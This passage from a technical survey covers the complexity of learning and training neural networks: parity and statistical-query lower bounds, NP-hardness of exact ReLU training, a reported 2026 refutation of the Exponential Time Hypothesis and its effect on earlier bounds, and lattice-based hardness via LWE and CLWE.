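v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 0, v₃ = 1,

so v₃ = 1, v₂ = 1 and v₁ = 0, and S contains positions 2 and 3. For d = 30, forty random examples contain thirty independent equations at least 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination solves them in a fraction of a second. The barrier applies to algorithms that work from averages, and elimination uses each example exactly.

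As with the XOR formulas in Daniely's proof, elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because it adds equations and the errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 30 equations is right only 50.06% of the time. Several cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels.

Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch, is a borderline case. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that it learns parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial weights are specially prepared, though not dependent on S. A suitable network trained this way can imitate any polynomial-time learner. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues remark in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020)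 that an unconditional proof that stochastic gradient descent fails would therefore prove P ≠ NP. For standard networks with standard initial weights, the evidence about small batches comes from experiments.

### Parities of a few bits

The bound weakens when there are fewer possible targets. If S contains 4 of the 30 bits, there are 27,405 possibilities instead of about a billion, and the gradient may vary by G/166 instead of G/32,768. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training can use this larger signal.

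The experiments used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, subsets of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. The 15 main designs ranged from two-layer networks with up to 1,000 hidden units to a single unit with a sine-wave output. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers and networks with the minimum number of units also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16.

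On these small problems, the number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n, the number of input bits, with an exponent proportional to k, the size of the subset. This is fairly close to the limit for statistical query algorithms with constant tolerance, which need on the order of nᵏ queries. The exponent grew for larger n, so the pattern doesn't continue indefinitely.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Barak and colleagues found evidence that the program was not stumbling on S by luck, although the pattern looks like random search. Random search is most likely to succeed right at the start, yet none of a million runs finished much earlier than usual. Training also did not speed up in proportion to the number of hidden units, which went as high as three million.

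They explain the progress with a calculation for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs with x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0. If position i is in S, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the result is a product of k + 1 bits, which is less correlated with the sign of the sum. For n = 31 and k = 4, the gradient entries have size 0.0025 at the four positions in S and 0.0003 at the other 27. Averaging over a few million examples is enough to identify S from the four largest entries.

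Barak and colleagues used this to prove that two-layer ReLU networks learn parities of k bits when k is even, with batches of about nᵏ examples and weights that start at random signs. Their proof does not cover small batches, where training seems to add up the same faint signal over many steps. In plots, the relevant weights grow steadily while the error is still flat. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, they proved that the error stays above 49% for nearly the whole run.

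When they reused a small fixed training set, the network first memorized the labels and only much later began to predict new ones correctly.

### Natural inputs or natural targets

Random bits are artificial inputs, but gradient training can also fail on smooth inputs such as Gaussian vectors. Shamir showed that an assumption about the inputs alone, or about the target alone, is not enough to guarantee that gradient training succeeds.

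For natural inputs, he used targets that are periodic functions of a weighted sum, such as cos(2π w*·x) with a hidden vector w*. Suppose we know this form and only have to find w*, by minimizing the average squared difference between cos(2π w·x) and the target. With Gaussian inputs, the loss is almost exactly

1 − e^(−2π²|w − w*|²) − e^(−2π²|w + w*|²)

unless w or w* is close to zero. It has its minima at w* and −w*, its maximum at 0, and no other points where the gradient is exactly zero. But at distance 1 from w*, it is only 3 billionths below its value on the surrounding plateau. In 100 dimensions, if w* has length 5 and we start from a random vector of the same length, the distance is about 7. The gradient there gives practically no direction.

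Shamir proved that this happens for every bounded periodic function that isn't too irregular, for mixtures of smooth distributions, and for any network trained on the data. If the inputs are Gaussian and w* has length 2r and a random direction, the variance of the gradient is exponentially small in the smaller of d and r². Suppose each gradient also contains a tiny error, which for moderate d and r is smaller than a computer's rounding error. Then a method with fewer than exponentially many steps almost always returns the same predictor whatever w* is. A two-layer ReLU network can compute a zigzag version of these targets on any bounded region.

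For natural targets, Shamir considered sums of ReLU units clipped to the range from 0 to 1, with any linearly independent weight vectors. If the target is fixed in advance, a learner can trivially succeed by returning it, so he considered only learners whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix. Gradient descent has this property if one first linearly transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

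Suppose such a learner could handle one weight matrix W* for every input distribution. Any other weight matrix W of the same kind equals MᵀW* for some invertible M, so the network with weights W gives x the same output that the network with weights W* gives Mx. The learner would therefore succeed for every network of this kind. Under the assumption about random logical formulas that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used in 2014, this is impossible if the number of units grows with d. Daniely and Vardi's theorem for random weights later removed the restriction on the learner.

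### ReLU units that cancel

A network needs many units or large weights to represent Shamir's periodic targets. In 2020 two groups independently proved lower bounds for ordinary one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and error-free labels.

Goel and colleagues built their networks from parities. For a subset S of k coordinates, the network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways of attaching signs to those coordinates, and the output weight is the product of the signs. For k = 2 this is

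[max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)]/√2,

which simplifies to (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2. Its sign is the sign of x₁x₂, so it is a continuous relative of a parity. Flipping the sign of a coordinate in S flips the sign of the output, and flipping any other coordinate changes nothing. Two networks with different subsets are therefore orthogonal under every input distribution that looks the same after such flips, including the Gaussian.

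With 100 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, k is 10 and there are about 17 trillion such networks. For the squared loss, the labels enter the gradient only through averages of the form E[y·g(x)], which theorists call correlational queries. The argument for parities then shows that gradient descent on any network of polynomial size fails to learn these networks in polynomial time. If the labels are instead random signs whose probabilities depend on the target network's output, all statistical query algorithms fail.

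Goel and colleagues trained networks with 640 tanh units to learn a target with 128 tanh units from 6,000 examples with 14 inputs each. The training error fell almost to zero, but the test error stayed high. There are only 3,432 targets of this form for 14 inputs, so a program written for this construction could have tried them all.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, needed far fewer units. They put 2k units in a plane so that their effects cancel. We can see how this works with eight units whose weight vectors point at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and whose output weights alternate between 1 and −1. Units in opposite directions combine into absolute values, so the network computes

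f(x, y) = |x| + |y| − (|x + y| + |x − y|)/√2.

Rotating the plane by 45° swaps the positive and negative units, so it flips the sign of f. Around any circle centered at the origin, a polynomial in x and y of degree 3 or less is a sum of waves with at most three full periods. Adding up the values of such a wave at eight equally spaced angles, with alternating signs, gives zero. So f has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below 4. With 2k units, for even k, the same holds for every degree below k.

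Diakonikolas and colleagues hide this function by applying it to the projection of a d-dimensional input onto a random plane. Two random planes in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and the correlation between the resulting functions shrinks like the k-th power of the planes' overlap. If the overlap is 0.01 and there are 16 units, so k = 8, the correlation is about 10⁻¹⁶. A correlational query then needs an accuracy of about 10⁻⁸, which takes about 10¹⁶ examples, to narrow down the plane. In general, the learner needs either queries with accuracy d^(−ck), for some constant c > 0, or exponentially many queries.

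The cancellation requires negative output weights. If all the output weights are positive, the average of f(x)·((u·x)² − 1) is positive for every direction u except those perpendicular to all the units, where it is zero. A program can therefore estimate these averages, find the few relevant directions and search among them. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time for up to roughly √(log d) units.

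The cancellation must also be exact. If one of the eight output weights is 1.01 instead of 1, the average of f(x)·x becomes a vector of length 0.005 along that unit's weights, and a few thousand examples per input coordinate are enough to detect it. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* emphasizes that none of the earlier hardness results for fixed input distributions still holds after small random changes to the weights.

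### Two hidden layers

Both lower bounds for exact, real-valued labels cover only correlational queries, and more general queries can exploit such labels. Suppose no two functions in a finite family agree, except on inputs of probability zero. The learner can split the family in half and query the probability that the label equals the output of some function in the first half. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 if not, so repeated halving identifies one of 17 trillion functions in 44 queries. Each query may take an enormous amount of computation, but only the number of queries matters in this model. An observation of this kind by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had led many to think that lower bounds for general queries were out of reach without noise.

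Chen, Gollakota and colleagues got around this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) by using networks that all give the same output on many inputs. They refined Daniely and Vardi's method for moving hard functions from bits to Gaussian inputs so that it needs one fewer layer. Roughly, each network uses steep ReLU ramps to compute the sign of each coordinate, then outputs the parity of a hidden subset of the signs. The ramps give wrong values near zero, so the network outputs 0 when any coordinate is too close. With 100 coordinates and a margin of 0.01 on each side of zero, about 45% of inputs keep their parity label, and every network outputs 0 on the rest.

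Anyone with labelled examples of a parity can turn them into examples for such a network without knowing the subset. They draw each coordinate's size as the absolute value of a Gaussian, use the bits as signs, and change the label to 0 if any size is below the margin. A learner for these networks would therefore learn parities. So no statistical query algorithm can learn two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size to small error with polynomially many queries of reasonable accuracy, even with Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels.

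The theorem covers only statistical query algorithms, so it does not rule out methods like Gaussian elimination. Under a lattice-related assumption, Chen and colleagues also ruled out all polynomial-time algorithms. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) later did the same for networks with one hidden layer and slightly noisy labels.

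## Exact training of ReLU networks, 2018 to 2026

Researchers took much longer to settle the complexity of finding the best weights for a fixed list of points for ReLU networks than for threshold networks. Several papers cited Blum and Rivest as having shown that training ReLU networks is NP-hard, but Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, could not see how this follows from a theorem about threshold units. They gave a new proof for the smallest case, a single ReLU.

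### One ReLU and set cover

If some ReLU fits the data exactly, linear programming can find it efficiently. Each point with a positive label y gives the equation w·x + b = y, and each point labelled 0 gives the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0. If no ReLU fits exactly, the algorithm must choose which points to put on the flat side, where the output is 0. For any given choice, finding the weights with the least squared error is a routine calculation, but there can be a huge number of ways to divide the points.

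Manurangsi and Reichman reduce from set cover, which asks whether c of the given sets together contain every element. The ReLU has one weight for each set and two more, u and v. The bias is 0 here, and a small change to the data handles other biases. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, and c = 2. The first seven columns below give the data, in which one label is a small number, ε = 0.001. The last column gives the ReLU's output for the weights A = −1, B = 0, C = −1, u = 1 and v = 0.001.

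| Point | A | B | C | u | v | Label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| element 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| set B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| set C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
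| v (c + 1 copies) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The label 1 keeps the weight u close to 1. To output 0 at an element's point, the ReLU then needs a clearly negative weight on at least one set that contains the element, so the sets with clearly negative weights must form a cover. The total squared error is ε² for each of these sets, because the ReLU outputs 0 instead of ε at the set's own point. Here the smallest cover is A and C, so the least possible error is 2ε². In general, some ReLU has error at most cε² exactly when c sets are enough to cover every element.

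The proof depends on the ReLU outputting zero for every negative input. A set adds ε² to the training error whether its weight is −0.1 or −1,000, so training involves a yes-or-no choice for each set. With a linear unit, the error would grow with the size of the weight, and ordinary least squares would find the best fit.

The errors in this data set are about a millionth, but it is also hard to get within a large factor of the least error. For this, Manurangsi and Reichman replace the sets with a circuit of AND and OR gates and ask how few inputs must be on for the output to be on. Each wire gets a weight. If wire j is the OR of wires 1 and 2, a point with 1 in position j and −1 in positions 1 and 2, labelled 0, forces

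wⱼ ≤ w₁ + w₂,

so the weight of j can be 1 only if at least one of the other two is positive. Two similar points handle an AND. Each input that is on again costs ε². It is NP-hard to approximate the smallest number of inputs within a factor that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the circuit's size, and the same is now true of the least squared error.

This requires large inputs or weights. If all inputs and weights have length at most 1, Manurangsi and Reichman's algorithm finds k ReLUs whose error is within ε of the minimum, in time 2^((k/ε)^O(1)) times a power of n. It searches exhaustively for the best fit to a random sample of the data, whose size depends on k and ε.

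### Two or more ReLUs

Manurangsi and Reichman proved by reduction from 3SAT that, with two ReLUs, deciding whether some weights give zero error is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any factor of the minimum, because it would have to reach zero error whenever the minimum is zero. In 2021, together with Surbhi Goel and Adam Klivans, they extended the zero-error result to every fixed number of ReLUs greater than one.

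At about the same time, Santanu Dey, Guanyi Wang and Yao Xie showed that training a single ReLU is NP-hard, and Digvijay Boob, Dey and Guanghui Lan showed that it is hard to achieve zero error with two hidden ReLUs whose combined output passes through a third.

In all these proofs, the number of input dimensions grows with the size of the set cover instance or the formula.

### Training by listing the splits

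In 2018 Raman Arora and colleagues gave an exact training algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of dimensions d and the number of hidden units k are fixed. It relies on the fact that a hyperplane can divide n points in only about nᵈ ways. For example, a line can divide 100 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, in 9,902 ways if swapping the two sides counts as a different way.

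The algorithm tries every combination of a split for each hidden unit and a sign, + or −, for each output weight. Fixing these determines which units are active at each point, so the network's output there is a weighted sum of unknowns, and finding the best weights is a convex problem. (A convex problem has no misleading local minima.) The total time is about

2ᵏ · n^(dk)

multiplied by a power of the input's length. For 100 points in the plane, one ReLU takes about 20,000 combinations and four take about 10¹⁷. Arora and colleagues asked whether the number of units could be removed from the exponent if the dimension stayed fixed.

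### A hard problem in the plane

Froese and Hertrich proved that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network can fit a data set exactly is NP-hard, even when every input has only two coordinates.

Their basic shape is a levee, which is a long embankment with a flat top. Write t = x₂ − s·x₁, where s is the slope of the levee's direction in the plane. Four ReLUs produce it:

max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2).

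At t = 0 this is 2 − 1 = 1, at t = 1.5 it is 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and at t = 3 it is 5 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 0. So the function is 1 along the middle of a strip, falls to 0 on both sides and stays there.

The selection gadget is a set of points that only a few levees can fit. Suppose the allowed slopes are −1, 0 and 1. The gadget starts with three parallel vertical lines close together. Each carries nine points, whose labels from bottom to top are

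0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

To follow this pattern along a line, a function made of straight pieces must bend upwards, then downwards twice, then upwards again. A network with four ReLUs can bend along only four lines, so it uses all of them here and cannot bend anywhere else. Four more points on the middle line fix where the bends occur. The first two bending lines must therefore be parallel to each other, and so must the last two.

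The slopes could still take any value between −1 and 1. The gadget therefore includes a few distant points labelled 0, which for these slopes are

(4, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2).

At x₁ = 4, the levee of slope 0 is positive only for x₂ strictly between −2 and 2, the levee of slope 1 between 2 and 6, and the levee of slope −1 between −6 and −2. All three are therefore 0 at the data points on this line. A levee of slope 0.1 is positive between −1.6 and 2.4, so its value at (4, 2) is 0.4 instead of 0. Froese and Hertrich proved that the three intended levees are the only functions with four bending lines that fit all 35 points.

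The reduction starts from a version of 3SAT in which every clause has three variables, none of them negated, and exactly one must be true. Each clause gets a gadget with three slopes, one for each choice of true variable. Each variable gets a gadget with two slopes, −1 for true and 1 for false. The gadgets are far apart along the vertical axis, and the network has four ReLUs per gadget.

Further points connect the choices. For every variable in every clause, a point labelled 1 lies where the clause's levee for choosing that variable would cross the variable's levee for false. The network must output 1 there, so exactly one of the two levees must be present, since both would give 2 and neither would give 0. A variable must therefore be true if the clause chooses it and false otherwise.

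One example formula has five variables and the clauses (v₅, v₄, v₃), (v₄, v₃, v₂) and (v₅, v₂, v₁). Setting only v₁ and v₃ to true gives each clause exactly one true variable. The reduction turns this formula into 279 points in the plane, with no coordinate larger than 330 in absolute value, and a network with 32 hidden units. These data are small enough to plot on graph paper, unlike the data in the hardness proofs for 51% accuracy. For larger formulas, the numbers of points and hidden units grow in proportion to the numbers of clauses and variables.

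The same argument works for threshold units, which need only two units per strip.

### When the dimension grows

The exponent in the running time of Arora and colleagues' algorithm also contains d. An algorithm running in time f(d)·n³, for some function f, would be far better than one running in time nᵈ. With 1,000 points, 10 dimensions and f(d) = 2ᵈ, the first would take about 10¹² steps and the second 10³⁰.

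A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input size, where d is the chosen parameter. Clique, which asks whether a graph contains s vertices that are all joined to one another, is the standard example of a problem that seems not to be FPT when s is the parameter. Trying every group of s vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about nˢ steps, and nobody knows how to remove s from the exponent. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would give one for clique. The conjecture that clique has no FPT algorithm is written FPT ≠ W[1], and it is stronger than P ≠ NP.

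Froese and Hertrich proved that fitting four ReLUs with zero error is W[1]-hard parameterized by d. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two point sets P and Q, meaning that every line segment from a point of P to a point of Q crosses at least one of the hyperplanes.

The data set labels the points of Q with 1 and the points of P with 0. It also adds a point very close to each end of every segment, with the same label as that end. Along each segment, the output must therefore stay at 1, drop steeply, and then level off at 0, so it must bend downwards once and upwards once. ReLUs with output weight −1 create the downward bends, and ReLUs with output weight 1 create the upward ones. One group has at most two of the four ReLUs, and at least one of that group's bending hyperplanes crosses each segment. So a perfect fit gives two separating hyperplanes.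 Conversely, a pair of ReLUs can produce a steep step along each separating hyperplane, and the two steps together fit the data.

The problem is easier when all output weights are positive, because the network then computes a convex function. Froese and Hertrich's algorithm decides whether a perfect fit exists in time 2^O(k²d) times a polynomial in the input length. It assigns the points one by one to linear pieces of the function. Convexity often determines a point's piece. When it doesn't, the algorithm must try several pieces, and each choice reduces the dimension of the set of possible weights, so any branch of the search contains at most k(d + 1) + 1 choices. If some error is allowed, the problem is W[1]-hard even for one ReLU, which Froese, Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier showed in 2022.

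### Exact fits with irrational weights

Training a network with one output is in NP. A list of the splits and signs is a short proof that a good fit exists, since a program can quickly find the best weights for them. This argument fails with two outputs because each hidden unit then has two output weights. A program can absorb the size of one into the hidden weights but not the ratio between the two, so the equations contain products of that unknown ratio and unknown weights.

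Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow showed in 2021 that such products can make training complete for the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. Training is then equivalent to deciding whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Their networks were not fully connected, but Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues later proved the same result for fully connected two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

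The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. One reason is that a solution may be too long to write down. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂², … are short, but x₄₀ has more than 165 billion digits. Solutions can also be irrational, and Bertschinger and colleagues built data sets with rational coordinates that only irrational weights can fit perfectly. Irrational weights matter only for a perfect fit, since rounding them to enough decimal places makes the error arbitrarily small.

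### Weights from a list

Engineers often restrict weights to a small set of values to save memory, which can make exact training harder. Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, proved that if each weight must come from a given finite list, training is NP-hard even with one data point, one input and linear units.

For example, suppose the input is 1, the label is 14, and a network has three hidden units whose weights can be 0 or 3, 0 or 5, and 0 or 9 respectively. If the output is the sum of the three units, a perfect fit means finding some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 that add up to 14. With many large numbers, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. If the weights could be any real numbers, a single unit with weight 14 would fit the label exactly.

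Doron-Arad notes that the theorem has no direct implication for quantization in practice, because engineers choose the list of values themselves.

### The fewest neurons

In October 2026, Lee considered the size of the network instead of its weights in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The problem is to find the fewest hidden neurons that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a target function within a given tolerance, where the target is given as a ReLU network of any depth. Lee proved that this is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs, including one.

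The proof encodes a 3SAT formula in the target. The target network reads the input, a number between 0 and 1, as a list of binary digits, so that 0.101… means the first variable is true, the second false and the third true. It outputs 1 on a tiny interval for each assignment that satisfies the formula, and 0 on the rest of the range. A very low bump elsewhere ensures that the target is never the zero function. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the constant 0 is a good enough approximation and needs no neurons. Otherwise, every good enough approximation needs at least d + 2 neurons.

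The hard part is deciding whether a given large network is close to zero everywhere. With one input and 100 variables, each interval is about 10⁻³¹ wide and the tolerance is about 5 × 10⁻³², so a random sample of inputs would almost certainly miss such an interval. The theorem is therefore of little use for choosing the size of a network for a data set.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

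Many lower bounds on training time depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. A program can solve 3SAT with n variables by trying all 2ⁿ assignments, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes only about 1.618ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit, so that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

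The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted it. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* the next day. An internal Claude model had found that algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

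According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses of any fixed length is satisfiable, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n / √(log n)).

The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Since log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, the algorithm eventually runs faster than cⁿ for every fixed c > 1, including 1.618ⁿ. However, the ratio shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent would fall to n/2 only when n reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

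Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything beyond trying every assignment. The version that achieves the bound above needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler version in the main text needs 2^(10¹⁰) variables. So both versions are exhaustive search on any formula that a computer can store. Szeider also checked that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result.

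Simpler proofs followed within days, including one by Ryan O'Donnell. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary, self-contained refutation in 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The result does not show that P = NP, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial. It also gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, since translating them into 3SAT creates too many variables.

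### Which training results lose their premise

Sorted by assumption, the results on training divide as follows.

| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squared error with one ReLU, zero error with two (Manurangsi and Reichman) | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| Zero error with two inputs and many ReLUs (Froese and Hertrich) | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| Weights from a finite list, one data point (Doron-Arad) | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
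| Fewest neurons for a given target (Lee) | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No time f(d) times a fixed power of n for four ReLUs (Froese and Hertrich) | FPT ≠ W[1] | assumption still open |
| For four ReLUs, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d (Froese and Hertrich) | ETH | assumption false |
| With weights from a list, the exponent must grow almost in proportion to k (Doron-Arad) | ETH | assumption false |
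| Some lower bounds on the time to come within a small ε of the best error (Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman) | Gap-ETH | assumption false |

Gap-ETH is a stronger form of ETH in which exponential time is necessary even to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates some fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that solves 3SAT exactly also makes this distinction, so if ETH fails, Gap-ETH fails too.

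ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so theorists have lost one reason to believe it, but the new algorithm does not refute it. The usual translation of the clique problem into 3SAT uses at least one variable per vertex, and a running time of 2^(n/10), say, is much slower than the n⁵ steps needed to check every group of five vertices.

The bounds in the last three rows could still be true. The reductions turn formulas and graphs into training data, so a faster algorithm for 3SAT does not give a faster way to train networks. Nobody has found an algorithm that beats these bounds, but no proof from a plausible assumption now rules one out.

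The proofs about improper learning are also unaffected. They assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new running time for 3SAT is much longer than polynomial.

### Networks with as many units as points

All the reductions for real weights limit the number of hidden units. If identical inputs have identical labels and there are at least as many ReLUs as data points, a perfect fit exists and can be found without a search.

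Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the labels are 5, −1 and 4, and the units are max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). Only the first unit is active at x = 1, so its output weight must be 5. At x = 2 the first unit contributes 10, so the second output weight must be −11. At x = 3 the first two units contribute 15 − 22 = −7, so the third output weight must be 11. Each new unit fits one more point without changing the output at the earlier ones. For inputs with many coordinates, the program first projects the points onto a line on which no two coincide.

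The levee data are easy to fit with far fewer units than this. Suppose we set every variable to false and pick any one variable from each clause. The corresponding levees fit every gadget and are wrong only at the crossing points for the chosen variables, one per clause, where the output is 2 instead of 1. Three more ReLUs can correct each of these points by adding a ridge thin enough to miss every other data point. So 32 + 9 = 41 units fit the 279 points perfectly, whatever the three clauses are. The question is hard only if the network can have at most 32 units.

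In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014), Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir labelled data with one network and trained others on that data. Gradient descent reached a low error much more easily when the trained network was several times larger than the one that had produced the labels.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of a standard ten-class collection, and ordinary image networks still learned to fit every label. Because the labels were random, predictions for new images were no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also proved, by the construction above, that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points. For these images, that is 103,072 weights.

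These experiments did not explain why gradient descent finds the fit. From 2018 several groups proved that it does if the network is wide enough. An early theorem by Simon Du and colleagues required on the order of n⁶ hidden units for n points, or 10¹⁸ for a thousand points, and later proofs reduced this greatly. In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed how to train two-layer networks by solving a single convex problem. The problem includes separate weights for every possible split of the points, so their method does not have to choose k splits, unlike the algorithm of Arora and colleagues. It takes polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. However, it adds a penalty for large weights, and the best network may need about as many units as there are points, so it does not contradict the hardness of the problem in the plane.

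Extra width does not guarantee a fit if the weights must come from a list. Doron-Arad's simplest example has one data point with label 2, two hidden units, and a list containing only 0, so no fit exists.

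## Hardness with Gaussian inputs from lattice problems, 2021 to 2026

Most lower bounds for Gaussian inputs cover only algorithms that work from averages, so an exact method, like Gaussian elimination for parities, might still have learned small networks from Gaussian data. Theorists have since ruled this out for several classes by hiding the solution of a lattice problem in Gaussian data. These results assume that certain lattice problems are hard.

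### Learning with errors

Regev introduced the learning with errors (LWE) problem in 2005. There is a secret list s of n whole numbers and a modulus q. Each sample consists of a random list a of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, together with

b = a·s + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. The task is to find s.

Without errors, elimination solves the problem. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), the list (4, 11) gives 67, which leaves the remainder 16, and (9, 2) gives 37, which leaves 3. We multiply the first equation by 9 and the second by 4, then subtract to get 91s₂ = 132, or 6s₂ = 13 modulo 17, so s₂ = 5. If the two remainders have errors of −1 and 1, they become 15 and 4, and the same steps give 6s₂ = 0, so s₂ = 0. Elimination turned two errors of size 1 into an error of 13, which is nearly as large as the modulus.

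Hardness proofs use the decision version of the problem, where the task is to distinguish LWE samples from samples in which b is random and independent of a. Learning parities from noisy labels is the special case of LWE with q = 2.

Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for learning with errors (LWE) would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate shortest-vector problems in every lattice. One of these problems, GapSVP, is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than some length t or longer than αt. In Regev's result, α is a fixed power of the dimension. The best known polynomial-time method, the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm of 1982, works only when α is exponentially large in the dimension.

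### The continuous version

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with Gaussian vectors. In continuous LWE, or CLWE, each x is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions, and its label is

z = γ(w·x) + e (mod 1),

where w is a hidden direction of length 1, γ is a known number and e is a small Gaussian error. The label is the fractional part of γ(w·x), slightly blurred.

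When d = 100 and γ = 2√d = 20, an input with w·x = 0.73 has γ(w·x) = 14.6 and a label of about 0.6. An input with w·x = 0.78 has γ(w·x) = 15.6 and also gets a label of about 0.6. The label goes through 20 full cycles for each unit step along w and doesn't change for a step at right angles to w. About 95% of inputs have w·x between −2 and 2, a range that covers 80 cycles.

As with Shamir's periodic targets, a guess at w is useful only if it is very accurate. Even a direction at distance 0.05 from w, an angle of about 3 degrees, predicts the labels almost no better than a random direction. In 100 dimensions, a random direction is this close to w with probability about 10⁻¹³⁰.

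Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√d and the error is at least some inverse power of d, an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate shortest vectors in every lattice. This holds even if the CLWE algorithm only distinguishes the labels from uniformly random numbers.

The reduction uses the dual of a lattice, which consists of the vectors u whose product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Suppose we have a point near a dual vector u, at u + v, and want to find the small offset v. For any lattice vector y,

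y·(u + v) = y·u + y·v,

and y·u is a whole number, so the fractional part depends only on y·v. In the plane, the grid of whole-number points is its own dual. With y = (3, −2), u = (4, 7) and v = (0.01, 0.03), the product is −2.03, which equals −0.03 modulo 1, and y·v is also −0.03. So random lattice vectors y, with these fractional parts as labels, are almost CLWE samples whose hidden direction is that of v. Adding a little Gaussian noise makes up the difference. An algorithm for CLWE then finds v, and a quantum step uses this to produce shorter lattice vectors. Repeating the two steps produces vectors that are short enough to solve the original problem.

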